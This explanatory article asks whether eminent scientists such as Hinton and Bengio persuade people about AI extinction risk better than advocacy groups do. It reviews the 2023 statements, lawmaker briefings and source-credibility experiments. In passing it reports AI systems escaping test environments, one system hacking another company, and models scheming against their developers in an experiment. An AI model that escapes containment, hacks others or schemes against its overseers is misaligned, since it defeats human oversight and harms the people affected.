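# Eminent scientists as messengers of AI risk

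## What the advice says and where it comes from

Researchers, company executives and advocacy groups have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Each is a messenger, the person or body to whom an audience attributes a message. Campaigners who want the warning to spread often hear that they should leave it to eminent scientists, meaning researchers whose standing a layperson can recognise from prizes, citations, textbooks or posts. The usual examples are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

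The advice rests on the idea that advocacy groups persuade less than eminent scientists do, and some advocates agree. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes meetings with British politicians on behalf of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI. García Martínez concedes that a policy advisor from such a group lacks "the authority or perceived credibility" to argue alone that AI poses an extinction risk, and so shows politicians a list of scientists and company heads who have signed a warning.

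In testable form, the advice is that the same warning moves the public and policymakers more when it comes from an eminent scientist than when it comes from an advocacy group. This would be a messenger effect, which is a difference in an audience's beliefs or policy support when the source changes but the message does not. An interview with Hinton and a campaign group's leaflet differ in their wording, their outlet and the people who choose to read them, so a stronger response to Hinton would not show that his name caused it. A proper test gives the same text to comparable audiences and varies only the source.

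The claim is also only about persuasion, and a name could persuade nearly everybody and still be poor evidence. The forum post *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* asks whether people bring up Hinton because his name persuades the public, because it persuades elites, or because his worry is itself strong evidence of danger.

### Three scientists and what a layperson can see

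Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, did pioneering work on artificial neural networks, the programs that learn from examples and underlie ChatGPT and its successors. They shared the Turing Award in 2019 with Yann LeCun, then at Meta (Fortune, 2023). Hinton also won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and Bengio led the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig.

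The public recognizes some of these credentials more readily than others. A Nobel Prize needs no explanation, but the Turing Award does, and the Associated Press (2023) described it to readers as "the top computer science prize". A textbook or a citation count means little to most people until somebody explains its significance. This makes Russell harder to present to the public than Hinton, though a prize for work on neural networks does not make its holder the better judge of how AI will affect the world. Signatories can also gain credentials after signing. García Martínez introduces the 2023 signatories to politicians as "Nobel Prize winners", a title Hinton did not yet hold when he signed.

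### The 2023 extinction statement

That signature was on a 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the organisers first showed the statement to a few high-profile experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed.

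The organisers took care over how they presented the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had "Top AI Scientists" in its headline and listed signatories by category: the chief executives of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), the writers of the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, three Turing Award winners, the two most cited computer scientists (Hinton and Bengio), the people behind well-known systems, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Much of this list describes standing within a field in terms that an outsider can rank. Staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

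The Center for AI Safety's page for the *Statement on AI Risk* has two labels for signatories, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and divides them a little oddly. Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all run AI companies, but only Hassabis and Amodei are listed as scientists. Martin Hellman, one of the three Turing Award winners in the press release, is listed under "Other Notable Figures", while Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, is listed as a scientist.

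Reporters did not keep to the organisers' framing. Roose's headline in the *New York Times* attributed the warning to "industry leaders", and Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, attributed it to "industry professionals". Goudarzi quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who mocked the signatories as "AI bros" trying to distract people from their own practices. So on its first day the document was already being attributed to at least two different groups, depending on who described it. Even when organisers collect eminent signatures, the audience may see a warning from executives.

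CAIS gave two aims on the statement's page: to make the most severe risks easier to discuss, and to "create common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that this mattered inside the field because extinction risk had been a taboo topic for most of Krueger's career, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Hendrycks similarly told Roose that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers" when many colleagues had worries they voiced in private.

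These aims are narrower than the advice people now attach to the statement. CAIS wanted to correct a mistaken belief about what experts think, and eminent signatories are nearly indispensable for that because their signatures show what they think. Whether learning that Hinton is worried makes a reader worried too is a separate question.

### The pause letter of March 2023

Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute (FLI), another non-profit, had published a longer text, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Bengio and Russell signed, along with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Hinton did not, as UCLA Blueprint's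 *Table Talk* (2023) noted, and Roose observed that few signatures came from the leading AI companies.

The single sentence in May attracted signatories that the letter had not. Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks or the remedies, and that a menu of 30 proposals "dilutes the message". But a legislator who accepts all 22 words still doesn't know what to vote for, and the signatories' eminence doesn't support any specific bill, because they never endorsed one. An organiser can expect fewer famous people to sign a more precise request. Two documents are not much to generalise from, but one would expect the same of any coalition.

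### Why the source might matter

The advice relies on what psychologists call source credibility, which is how expert and how trustworthy an audience takes a messenger to be. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) define expertise as the perception that a source is able to make valid statements on a topic, and trustworthiness as the perception that it is willing to communicate what is correct.

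A messenger can seem expert without seeming trustworthy, or the reverse. The head of an AI company has obvious expertise, but a listener may suspect a commercial motive. An advocacy group may strike the same listener as sincere but ill-informed, or as well informed but committed to its conclusion in advance. Prizes and textbooks are mostly evidence of expertise. The evidence for Hinton's trustworthiness is that he left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk more freely. Fortune pointed out that Bengio was the only one of the three 2019 prizewinners who had not taken a job with a technology giant.

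The classic experiment, from Yale, is reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951). Students in a history course received a booklet of four articles on current topics, each with an author or periodical named at the end. The text of each article was the same whichever source was named. For an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, half the booklets named J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the atomic bomb laboratory, and the rest named *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Beforehand, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, straight after, and four weeks later. The main analysis covers the 61 students who were present all three times.

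The table gives the share of cases in which opinion was closer to the article's conclusion than before reading, minus the share in which it was further away.

| Topic | Credible source: at once | Credible source: after 4 weeks | Discredited source: at once | Discredited source: after 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | 23% | 16% | 13% | 20% |
| Atomic submarines | 36% | 20% | 0% | 14% |
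| Steel shortage | 23% | 11% | −4% | 12% |
| Future of cinemas | 13% | 3% | 17% | 10% |
| All four | 23% | 12% | 7% | 14% |

Immediately after reading, students changed their opinions to match the argument more than three times as often when the source was credible. They learned the facts equally well either way, getting about 3.3 of four quiz questions right, so the source's name affected whether they accepted the argument rather than whether they learned it. On the topic of cinemas, the effect was slightly reversed, and a film-gossip columnist was a little more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

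Four weeks later the advantage had gone. Hovland and Weiss called the late gain for discredited sources the "sleeper effect", a term from Hovland's wartime work on army films. More than half of the students could still name the discredited source after four weeks, so Hovland and Weiss preferred the explanation that readers stop spontaneously connecting the content with its source, rather than forgetting the source altogether. They expected an exception when a person is so closely linked with a position that thinking of the issue brings that person to mind. Hinton may by now be such a case for AI risk. If so, readers would keep connecting him with the issue for longer than the students connected Oppenheimer with submarines.

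The submarine row sets an eminent physicist against an organisation with an agenda, but it does not directly test the advice, because few audiences regard a domestic non-profit the way Yale students regarded *Pravda* in the early Cold War. The results also give no reason to prefer a person to an organisation as such, since three of the four credible sources were periodicals and two of the four discredited ones were individual columnists.

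*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled experiments from half a century, most of them on university students. It reports differences in *d*, or standard deviations; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. Messages from credible sources were more persuasive than the same messages from discredited ones, by 0.45 at first and by 0.24 when measured again, typically two or three weeks later. The gap narrowed mostly because the messages from credible sources lost some of their effect. Agreement with discredited sources rose by only 0.08, the same as among people who had read no message. It rose more, by about 0.25, when readers had the ability and motivation to think about the message and learned of the bad source only after reading it. An advocate who begins by naming an employer reveals the source before the message, and so cannot count on this larger rise.

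Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a source, and they said future research would need one. Kumkale and Albarracín could make that comparison, and found that a credible source was more persuasive than no source by 0.09, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, while a discredited source was less persuasive than no source by 0.31. They guess that readers assume a source is credible unless they learn otherwise.

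If that carries over to AI, how much a famous scientist adds as a messenger depends mainly on how the audience sees the alternative. The scientist should be much more persuasive than a group people actively distrust, but could be barely more persuasive than one they have never heard of and have no reason to doubt. Pornpitakpan's (2004) review of five decades of studies, *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, similarly found that credible sources usually persuade more, but that high credibility is a liability under certain conditions. None of this older research concerned AI, and few modern experiments come closer to the question.

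### Attention, belief and policy

All these experiments measure belief among people who have already read the message. Hovland and Weiss described their students as a "captive audience". Outside a classroom, somebody has to notice the warning first, and a Nobel laureate's name may well have most of its effect at that stage, by getting a story into the newspaper or securing a meeting with a minister. An experiment that gives everyone the same booklet cannot detect this advantage, which would be different from being more convincing.

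The pause letter shows that a warning can attract wide attention without achieving what it asks for. Its signatories grew from about a thousand to more than 30,000. Six months later, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the letter, credited it with starting the global conversation about AI risk. FLI also listed what had happened since: a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls showing public concern. But FLI had an interest in crediting its own letter, and the fact that these events came after it is weak evidence that it caused them, since ChatGPT had been in the news all year. The signatories got neither the pause nor the moratorium they had asked for.

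Effects on belief are also hard to determine from the record. In its press release for the May statement, CAIS cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. They answered before the 22-word statement came out, so it could not have caused their concern.

Organisers of both documents drew on the example of physicists who spoke up about nuclear weapons. CAIS quoted Oppenheimer. Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, recalled the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, two 1945 appeals in which scientists on the atomic bomb project urged restraint in using the bomb. The United States dropped the bombs despite these appeals, though it is hard to imagine messengers with more relevant expertise.

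Another difficulty in learning from these cases is that the eminent scientists and the advocacy groups worked together in both. CAIS, which describes its mission as research, field-building and advocacy, hosted the scientists' statement, chose the format and wrote the press release. FLI did the same for the pause letter and used famous names to recruit. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported on an email from FLI's president, Max Tegmark, with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Because the scientists supplied the credibility and the organisations supplied nearly everything else, we can't learn from either document how the same words would have fared under an advocacy group's name alone.

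## Choosing a messenger and presenting the warning

Eminent scientists and advocacy groups usually work together, so a campaigner rarely has to choose between them. In practice, the campaigner has to decide whose name the audience hears first. Lab insiders (current and former employees of AI companies), the companies' chief executives, advocacy groups and popular video creators can also deliver the warning, and opponents have a ready objection to each of them.

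### Who should speak

An eminent scientist has standing that a stranger can check and, if paid by a university, no product to sell. But other scientists with the same standing disagree. Hinton and Bengio signed an open letter on AI security in October 2026. LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, did not, and Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that he attributes recent security incidents mainly to engineering failures. Anyone who trusts Hinton because of the prize has the same reason to trust LeCun. Hinton and Bengio had also signed many earlier letters, as Nichols noted in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), and each new signature is presumably less newsworthy than the last.

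A lab insider can describe unreleased systems and what colleagues say in private. Resigning also costs money, which makes the insider's sincerity easier to believe. When politicians suspect hype, García Martínez tells them that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak publicly. But few laypeople can tell whether an unknown employee is a good researcher, so the employee has to rely on the employer's name for the credibility that Hinton gets from a prize.

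Chief executives have the best access. In late September 2026, several had lunch at the White House with President Trump and members of his Cabinet, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They also have the most obvious commercial motive. Senator Brian Schatz asked that day whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would put safety before profit. A politician can also respond to an executive's call for a slowdown by telling the executive to slow down, which wouldn't work as a reply to a professor. House Speaker Mike Johnson responded this way in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026): "If they want to slow it down, they should."

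An advocacy group has the least standing of its own, but its staff can write to hundreds of offices and meet those that reply. It may also be more welcome than the advice implies, because a campaigner can look fairly disinterested next to a company lobbyist. Several of the British politicians García Martínez met said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear from somebody about the risks.

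Popular video creators reach people who will never read an open letter, and their regular viewers already like them. But they have no expertise in AI, and a creator who takes a campaign's money has to disclose it, which draws attention back to the advocacy group. Interviewing a scientist adds expertise but doesn't remove the need to disclose the funding. Videos are also of limited use with ministers.

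The best messenger depends on what the audience doubts. Signatures from scientists can help persuade someone who thinks no serious researcher worries about extinction. A company insider is better placed to persuade someone who thinks the companies have the risk under control. A legislator who accepts the danger and wants to know what to do about it needs someone who can discuss a bill, famous or not.

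### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Almost nobody outside the AI industry had heard of Jacob Coxon before September 2026. Hajdari (2026) reports that Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of building AI systems there and at OpenAI. On X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and by the next night he was on CNN.

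Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced that post two days later, when it had 24.1 million views. A reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, had 40.2 million. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. PBS News Hour reported more than 70 million views for Coxon, and The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported more than 100 million. These figures could all be accurate, since Coxon wrote several posts and the counts kept rising. They measure how often a post appeared on a screen, not how many people believed it.

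Better-known researchers spoke up afterwards. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. A resignation was news, but Hinton's opinion no longer was, because he had been giving warnings since 2023. Coxon could testify to what people inside the companies believe, while Hinton could say whether that belief is reasonable.

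The episode also showed a weakness of insiders as messengers. Zeteo's writers took the warning seriously, but they asked the employees who agreed with Coxon "what took you all so long?" and whether they bore some responsibility themselves.

Politicians in Washington reacted within days, though it is hard to say what they were reacting to. On 12 September Amodei, Altman and Musk called for more government oversight. That night the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, spoke to the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar about a bill they were working on (Associated Press, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

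President Trump led the opposition, calling the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Johnson said that the industry's talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. A senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to write the first rules. In mid-September no bill had enough support to pass.

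On 29 September Trump and the executives signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The same day Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have given a new safety board access to advanced models at least 45 days before release. Warner needed unanimous consent, and Senator Ted Cruz objected.

By 4 December the position was far from what Trump had been saying in September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. It also reports that a White House body, the SI Force, had given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and it describes the administration's current practice as in effect a licensing regime.

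The News International credited Coxon's resignation letter with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which "a decade of hearings, forums, and vetoed bills" had failed to do. But Hajdari notes that the resignation followed a summer in which AI systems had escaped their test environments, and that a push in Congress to ban superintelligent AI was already under way. Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI because one of its systems had hacked another company. The incidents, the resignation and the executives' appeal came so close together that nobody can say what any one messenger achieved. The case does show that an unknown person can get the warning heard without an eminent scientist giving it first.

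### Statements and their signatories

A joint statement takes a scientist less effort than any other form of warning, because they only have to agree to a text. Its value as evidence depends on who signs and what the statement says, and both have varied widely since 2023.

| Date | Signatories | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI scientists, heads of AI companies and other notable figures | Extinction risk from AI should be a global priority |
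| October 2025 | AI scientists with politicians, broadcasters, royals and others | Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and public support |
| September 2026 | More than 100 AI experts | The leading AI companies need more independent oversight |
| October 2026 | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | An international body should oversee containment standards and incident reports |
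| November 2026 | More than 1,000 people, from safety researchers to accelerationists | Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" |

In 2023 CAIS wanted signatures that would show what experts thought. The Future of Life Institute recruited much more widely for its October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, and so did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser. Prince Harry's signature is no evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, but a politician can infer from Bannon's and Rice's signatures that voters on both sides might support a ban, and many legislators will care about that more than about citations. The drawback is that the celebrities may get the headline, as Harry and Meghan did in several newspapers.

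The signatories of October 2026 kept much closer to their own field. They wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and to report every containment failure to an international registry that would eventually be public. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, told Nichols that scientists had drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and computer security. The signatories' eminence is relevant to this request because computer scientists know about containment. The request was far more precise than the 2023 sentence, and Hinton and Bengio still signed it, so a precise text does not always deter famous people. However, neither Reuters nor Nichols mentions any head of an AI company among the signatories. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested a similar international board about two weeks earlier,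 so it will be hard to credit the letter if governments do create one. A month before, more than 100 experts had signed the letter on independent oversight (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*), so public letters from AI scientists were not rare by October.

CAIS took another approach in November 2026, with a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The signatories included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. People with such different views can agree that one company is unsafe, or that it doesn't live up to its own warnings, without agreeing that AI might kill everyone. So an advocate who cited these names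 as support for the extinction warning would be misusing them.

### Testimony and scientific assessments

A scientist has to do more to testify than to sign a statement. Witnesses can explain their reasons, face questions and back particular measures. On 25 July 2023, Bengio and Russell testified alongside Amodei before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired, with Hawley as its senior Republican. Russell asked for several measures more definite than anything people had committed to by signing the 2023 statement, including a compulsory "kill switch" for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves.

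Three years later, after AI systems had broken into other companies' computers, two members of the House had a kill-switch bill and Senator John Kennedy was planning a similar measure. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks that include loss of control. It would be a stretch to trace any of this to one hearing in 2023, but the two senators who heard the scientists were still working on the problem. A campaigner can't simply choose to present the warning at a hearing, because the committee picks the witnesses and may well seat an opponent beside them.

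A scientific assessment reviews the evidence at length and leaves policy to governments. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, is the main example. García Martínez quotes a speech that Peter Kyle, then the British secretary of state for science and technology, gave at the 2025 Munich Security Conference. Kyle named Bengio and cited the report's warning that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He then said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

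García Martínez now uses that speech when talking to other British politicians, so they hear a scientist's warning from a government minister. A minister who wants to raise an awkward subject can cite an official assessment more comfortably than a campaign group's leaflet. But an assessment takes many people many months to write and few people read it, so somebody still has to bring it to a minister's attention. Kyle's stronger words were his own, so an advocate should attribute them to him rather than to Bengio.

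### Briefing a lawmaker

García Martínez gives the fullest account of how an advocate uses eminent names in a meeting. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Cold emails worked better than she expected, provided she followed up persistently. About 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using tools like ChatGPT.

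García Martínez contrasts two ways of opening. An advocate who says "AI poses an extinction risk" will naturally be asked "How so?" and then has to prove the claim. The advocate can instead quote the 2023 statement and hand over the list of signatories. She does the second, briefly explaining who Hinton and Bengio are and pointing out the heads of the AI companies. The politician reads down the page and sometimes remarks, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Gates needed no introduction, which suggests that even eminent scientists may be less recognizable outside science than a famous businessman.

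García Martínez uses the list only to open the conversation. She then says that she too was surprised to see the people building AI sign such a thing, and wondered what was driving their concern. From there she explains how companies develop AI systems and why their developers don't fully understand them. If the politician suspects the executives of hyping their products, she points to the scientists and to employees who have resigned. She also uses newspaper articles, an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers, comparisons with bridges and medicines, and a poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before release. At the end she asks the politician to support ControlAI's campaign publicly.

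One in three did so, roughly two dozen people, acknowledging a concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had wrongly told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would back such strong wording.

The result does not show that the signatories' names made the difference. García Martínez reports no comparison group of politicians who got the blunt opening, and says only how they would likely reply to it. The parliamentarians chose to accept the invitation, so they were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored it. Those who heard about Hinton may also have heard about the polls, the bridges and the experiment, which could have persuaded them too. The two openings also differ in content as well as source. "AI poses an extinction risk" is a flat assertion, while the 2023 statement is about priorities and puts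 AI next to pandemics and nuclear war.

In a proper test, half the politicians would hear the same sentence attributed to ControlAI instead of the scientists. Even then, seventy meetings would be too few unless the effect were very large. If a third of the 35 politicians who heard the scientists' names signed up, well under a tenth of the other 35 would have to sign up for a standard statistical test to reliably detect the difference.

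The one-in-three figure may also suggest that advocacy groups can persuade politicians. The politicians met someone who worked for an advocacy group, and they put their names to that group's campaign. If advocacy groups were as unpersuasive as the advice supposes, this should not have happened so often. García Martínez would reply that she borrowed the scientists' credibility, and she may be right, but that would mean a group can borrow it without a scientist attending.

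An earlier American account, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, is less encouraging about results. In it, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus, then working at CAIS, held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. The extinction statement came out partway through, and Orpheus cited it from then on, but doesn't say whether the later meetings went any better. Staff were open-minded from the start, and some said they were already worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", a reference to the *Terminator* films.

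But belief led to little action. Many staffers were glad that somebody else was working on extinction risk but did not plan to work on it themselves. Orpheus counted about four who cared a lot and were well placed to help with legislation. Many asked for a draft bill, which Orpheus had not brought and would bring next time. A list of signatories cannot make up for the lack of a bill. Orpheus also warns that staffers are polite to everyone, so kind words after a meeting mean little. Orpheus instead looked for introductions to colleagues and requests for comment on draft work as signs of interest. García Martínez gives the same warning about British politicians.

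ControlAI later took its briefings to Washington and says it has given more than 100 to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. It doesn't say how many of those were with members, or how many of the people it briefed went on to support its campaign, so there is no American figure to compare with the British one yet.

### Getting the names right

An advocate who relies on other people's credibility has to report their positions accurately, because a staffer can check a signature in a minute. The most common temptation is to overstate what somebody signed. On its American page, ControlAI says that Nobel laureates, AI experts and company heads warn of extinction from superintelligent AI, and that "in light of this" it wants a global ban on developing it. Hinton and Bengio called for a prohibition in October 2025, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. The statement those three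 company heads signed in 2023 said only that reducing the risk should be a priority. An advocate could accurately say that the company heads acknowledge the risk, that some of the scientists also want a ban, and that ControlAI agrees with those scientists. None of these signatures counts as support for a particular bill, which the signatory would have to express separately.

Advocates should take the same care with probabilities. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next decade. Zeteo gives no period for Hinton's 10%, so they should not supply one. Coxon wrote that people in the industry believe AI *could* kill everyone by 2030, which is much weaker than believing it will.

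The dates of credentials also matter. Hassabis, like Hinton, became a Nobel laureate only in October 2024, with a share of the chemistry prize. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, which they received in 2019, and journalists use both years. A single clause can date the Nobel Prize accurately, as in "In 2023 the statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year."

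## Testing whether the messenger changes minds

Researchers could test the advice directly by showing several thousand people the same text about extinction risk. Each person would see it attributed to either an eminent scientist, an unknown scientist, an advocacy group, the chief executive of an AI company, or no one. Afterwards, everyone would say how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and which policies they support. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, so the evidence has to come from studies that differ from it in important ways.

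### Designing the missing experiment

The most important comparison is between the eminent scientist and the advocacy group. Comparing the eminent scientist with the unknown one would show whether fame adds anything to being a scientist. Comparing both the eminent scientist and the advocacy group with the version without a name would show whether the scientist makes the message more persuasive or the group makes it less persuasive.

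A researcher can't honestly put Hinton's name on a text he has never seen, but could show readers the 2023 extinction statement and vary the name attached to it. Every attribution would be true, because Hinton, Altman and many little-known academics signed the statement and CAIS published it. But the statement gives no reasons, so readers might rely on the name more than they would after a full article, and the experiment could overstate the messenger effect.

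The researchers would also need to check that participants know who the scientist is. Most Americans cannot name any living scientist, according to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*. A line of biography would help participants who have never heard of Hinton, though the experiment would then test his credentials more than his name. That is arguably more useful to a campaigner, who can always add the line. The researchers should also repeat the questions a few weeks later, since the advantage of Hovland and Weiss's credible sources had disappeared after four weeks.

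### Scientists, journalists and policy experts

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) has the closest design so far. It randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, and two read that AI's own electricity use could rival that of whole countries. Within each pair, one text credited the figures to scientists and the other to a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

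Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and by 30.4 when it cited the news. The positive text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points. What people read made a large difference, and the messenger made almost none. (One sentence in the paper's discussion suggests otherwise, but it seems to have lost a "not", since the abstract and the results both report little effect.)

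The messenger mattered for only one outcome. People who read the positive text were more drawn to an AI-enabled fridge if the text cited scientists. But with 14 outcomes and two texts, the survey allowed 28 possible comparisons, and chance alone should produce one or two such results at the usual 5% threshold. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment on household heating, in which Hafner and colleagues likewise found an effect from the framing of a message but not from the messenger.

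A campaigner can't tell from this whether Hinton would be a better messenger than an advocacy group. Both versions reported scientists' findings with the same precise figures. Neither named a scientist, and a news outlet is a different kind of messenger from a campaign.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests the effect of AI labels, but its experiment also allows a comparison between a human expert label and no label. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a short argument about one of four policy issues, such as salaries for college athletes. They told some participants that a policy expert had written it and others that an expert AI model had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the position rose by 10.7 points out of 100 with the human expert label and by 9.4 with no label. After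 adjustment for participants' earlier opinions, the human expert label added an estimated 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.0). The label may therefore have had no effect, and it is unlikely to have added more than about a third of the effect of the unlabeled argument.

Participants in this experiment knew the expert only by a number from 1 to 10. More importantly, Gallegos and colleagues designed every argument to cite two expert sources and quote another expert by name. The text on geoengineering, for example, quoted the climate scientist Alan Robock. People who saw no label therefore still read an expert's opinion. An advocate who quotes Hinton also gives readers an expert's opinion, and the result gives some reason to think that a scientist's byline adds little to a text that already quotes a scientist. But the experiment can't establish this, because every version included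 the quotations.

### How many people a test needs

Both experiments could have missed a small messenger effect. With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of *d*, the difference between the groups in standard deviations, is √(2/*n*). An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level if *d* is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). The number of people needed in each group is therefore *n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*², or about 15.7/*d*².

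The table applies this formula to the averages that Kumkale and Albarracín found in older persuasion research, and to two round numbers.

| Comparison | *d* | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Credible source against discredited source | 0.45 | 78 |
| No source against discredited source | 0.31 | 163 |
| A conventionally small effect | 0.20 | 393 |
| Half of that | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| Credible source against no source | 0.09 | 1,938 |

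Brodeur and colleagues designed the experiment to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. Pooling the positive and negative texts leaves 861 people who read a scientist's version and 856 who read a journalist's, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.135. Judging by the paper's standard errors, that is 7 or 8 points on the 200-point scale. The experiment would have had roughly an even chance of missing a messenger effect of five points. Still, its results make it very unlikely that the choice between scientist and journalist matters nearly as much as the content did.

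Researchers testing the advice should expect an effect of about 0.1 if participants treat an unfamiliar advocacy group much like an unnamed source. With 1,570 people in each of five groups, the test would need 7,850 participants. Paying each of them 75 cents, as Brodeur and colleagues did, would cost about $5,900 plus the survey platform's fees, which an advocacy group could afford.

Asking for opinions beforehand would further reduce the number of participants needed. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, people's earlier answers and the topic they read about accounted for 68% of the variation in their later answers. If the same held for AI risk, about 500 people per group would be enough. But people who have just given an answer may want to stay consistent with it, and Gallegos and colleagues even reminded participants what they had said.

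### Warnings about AI risk

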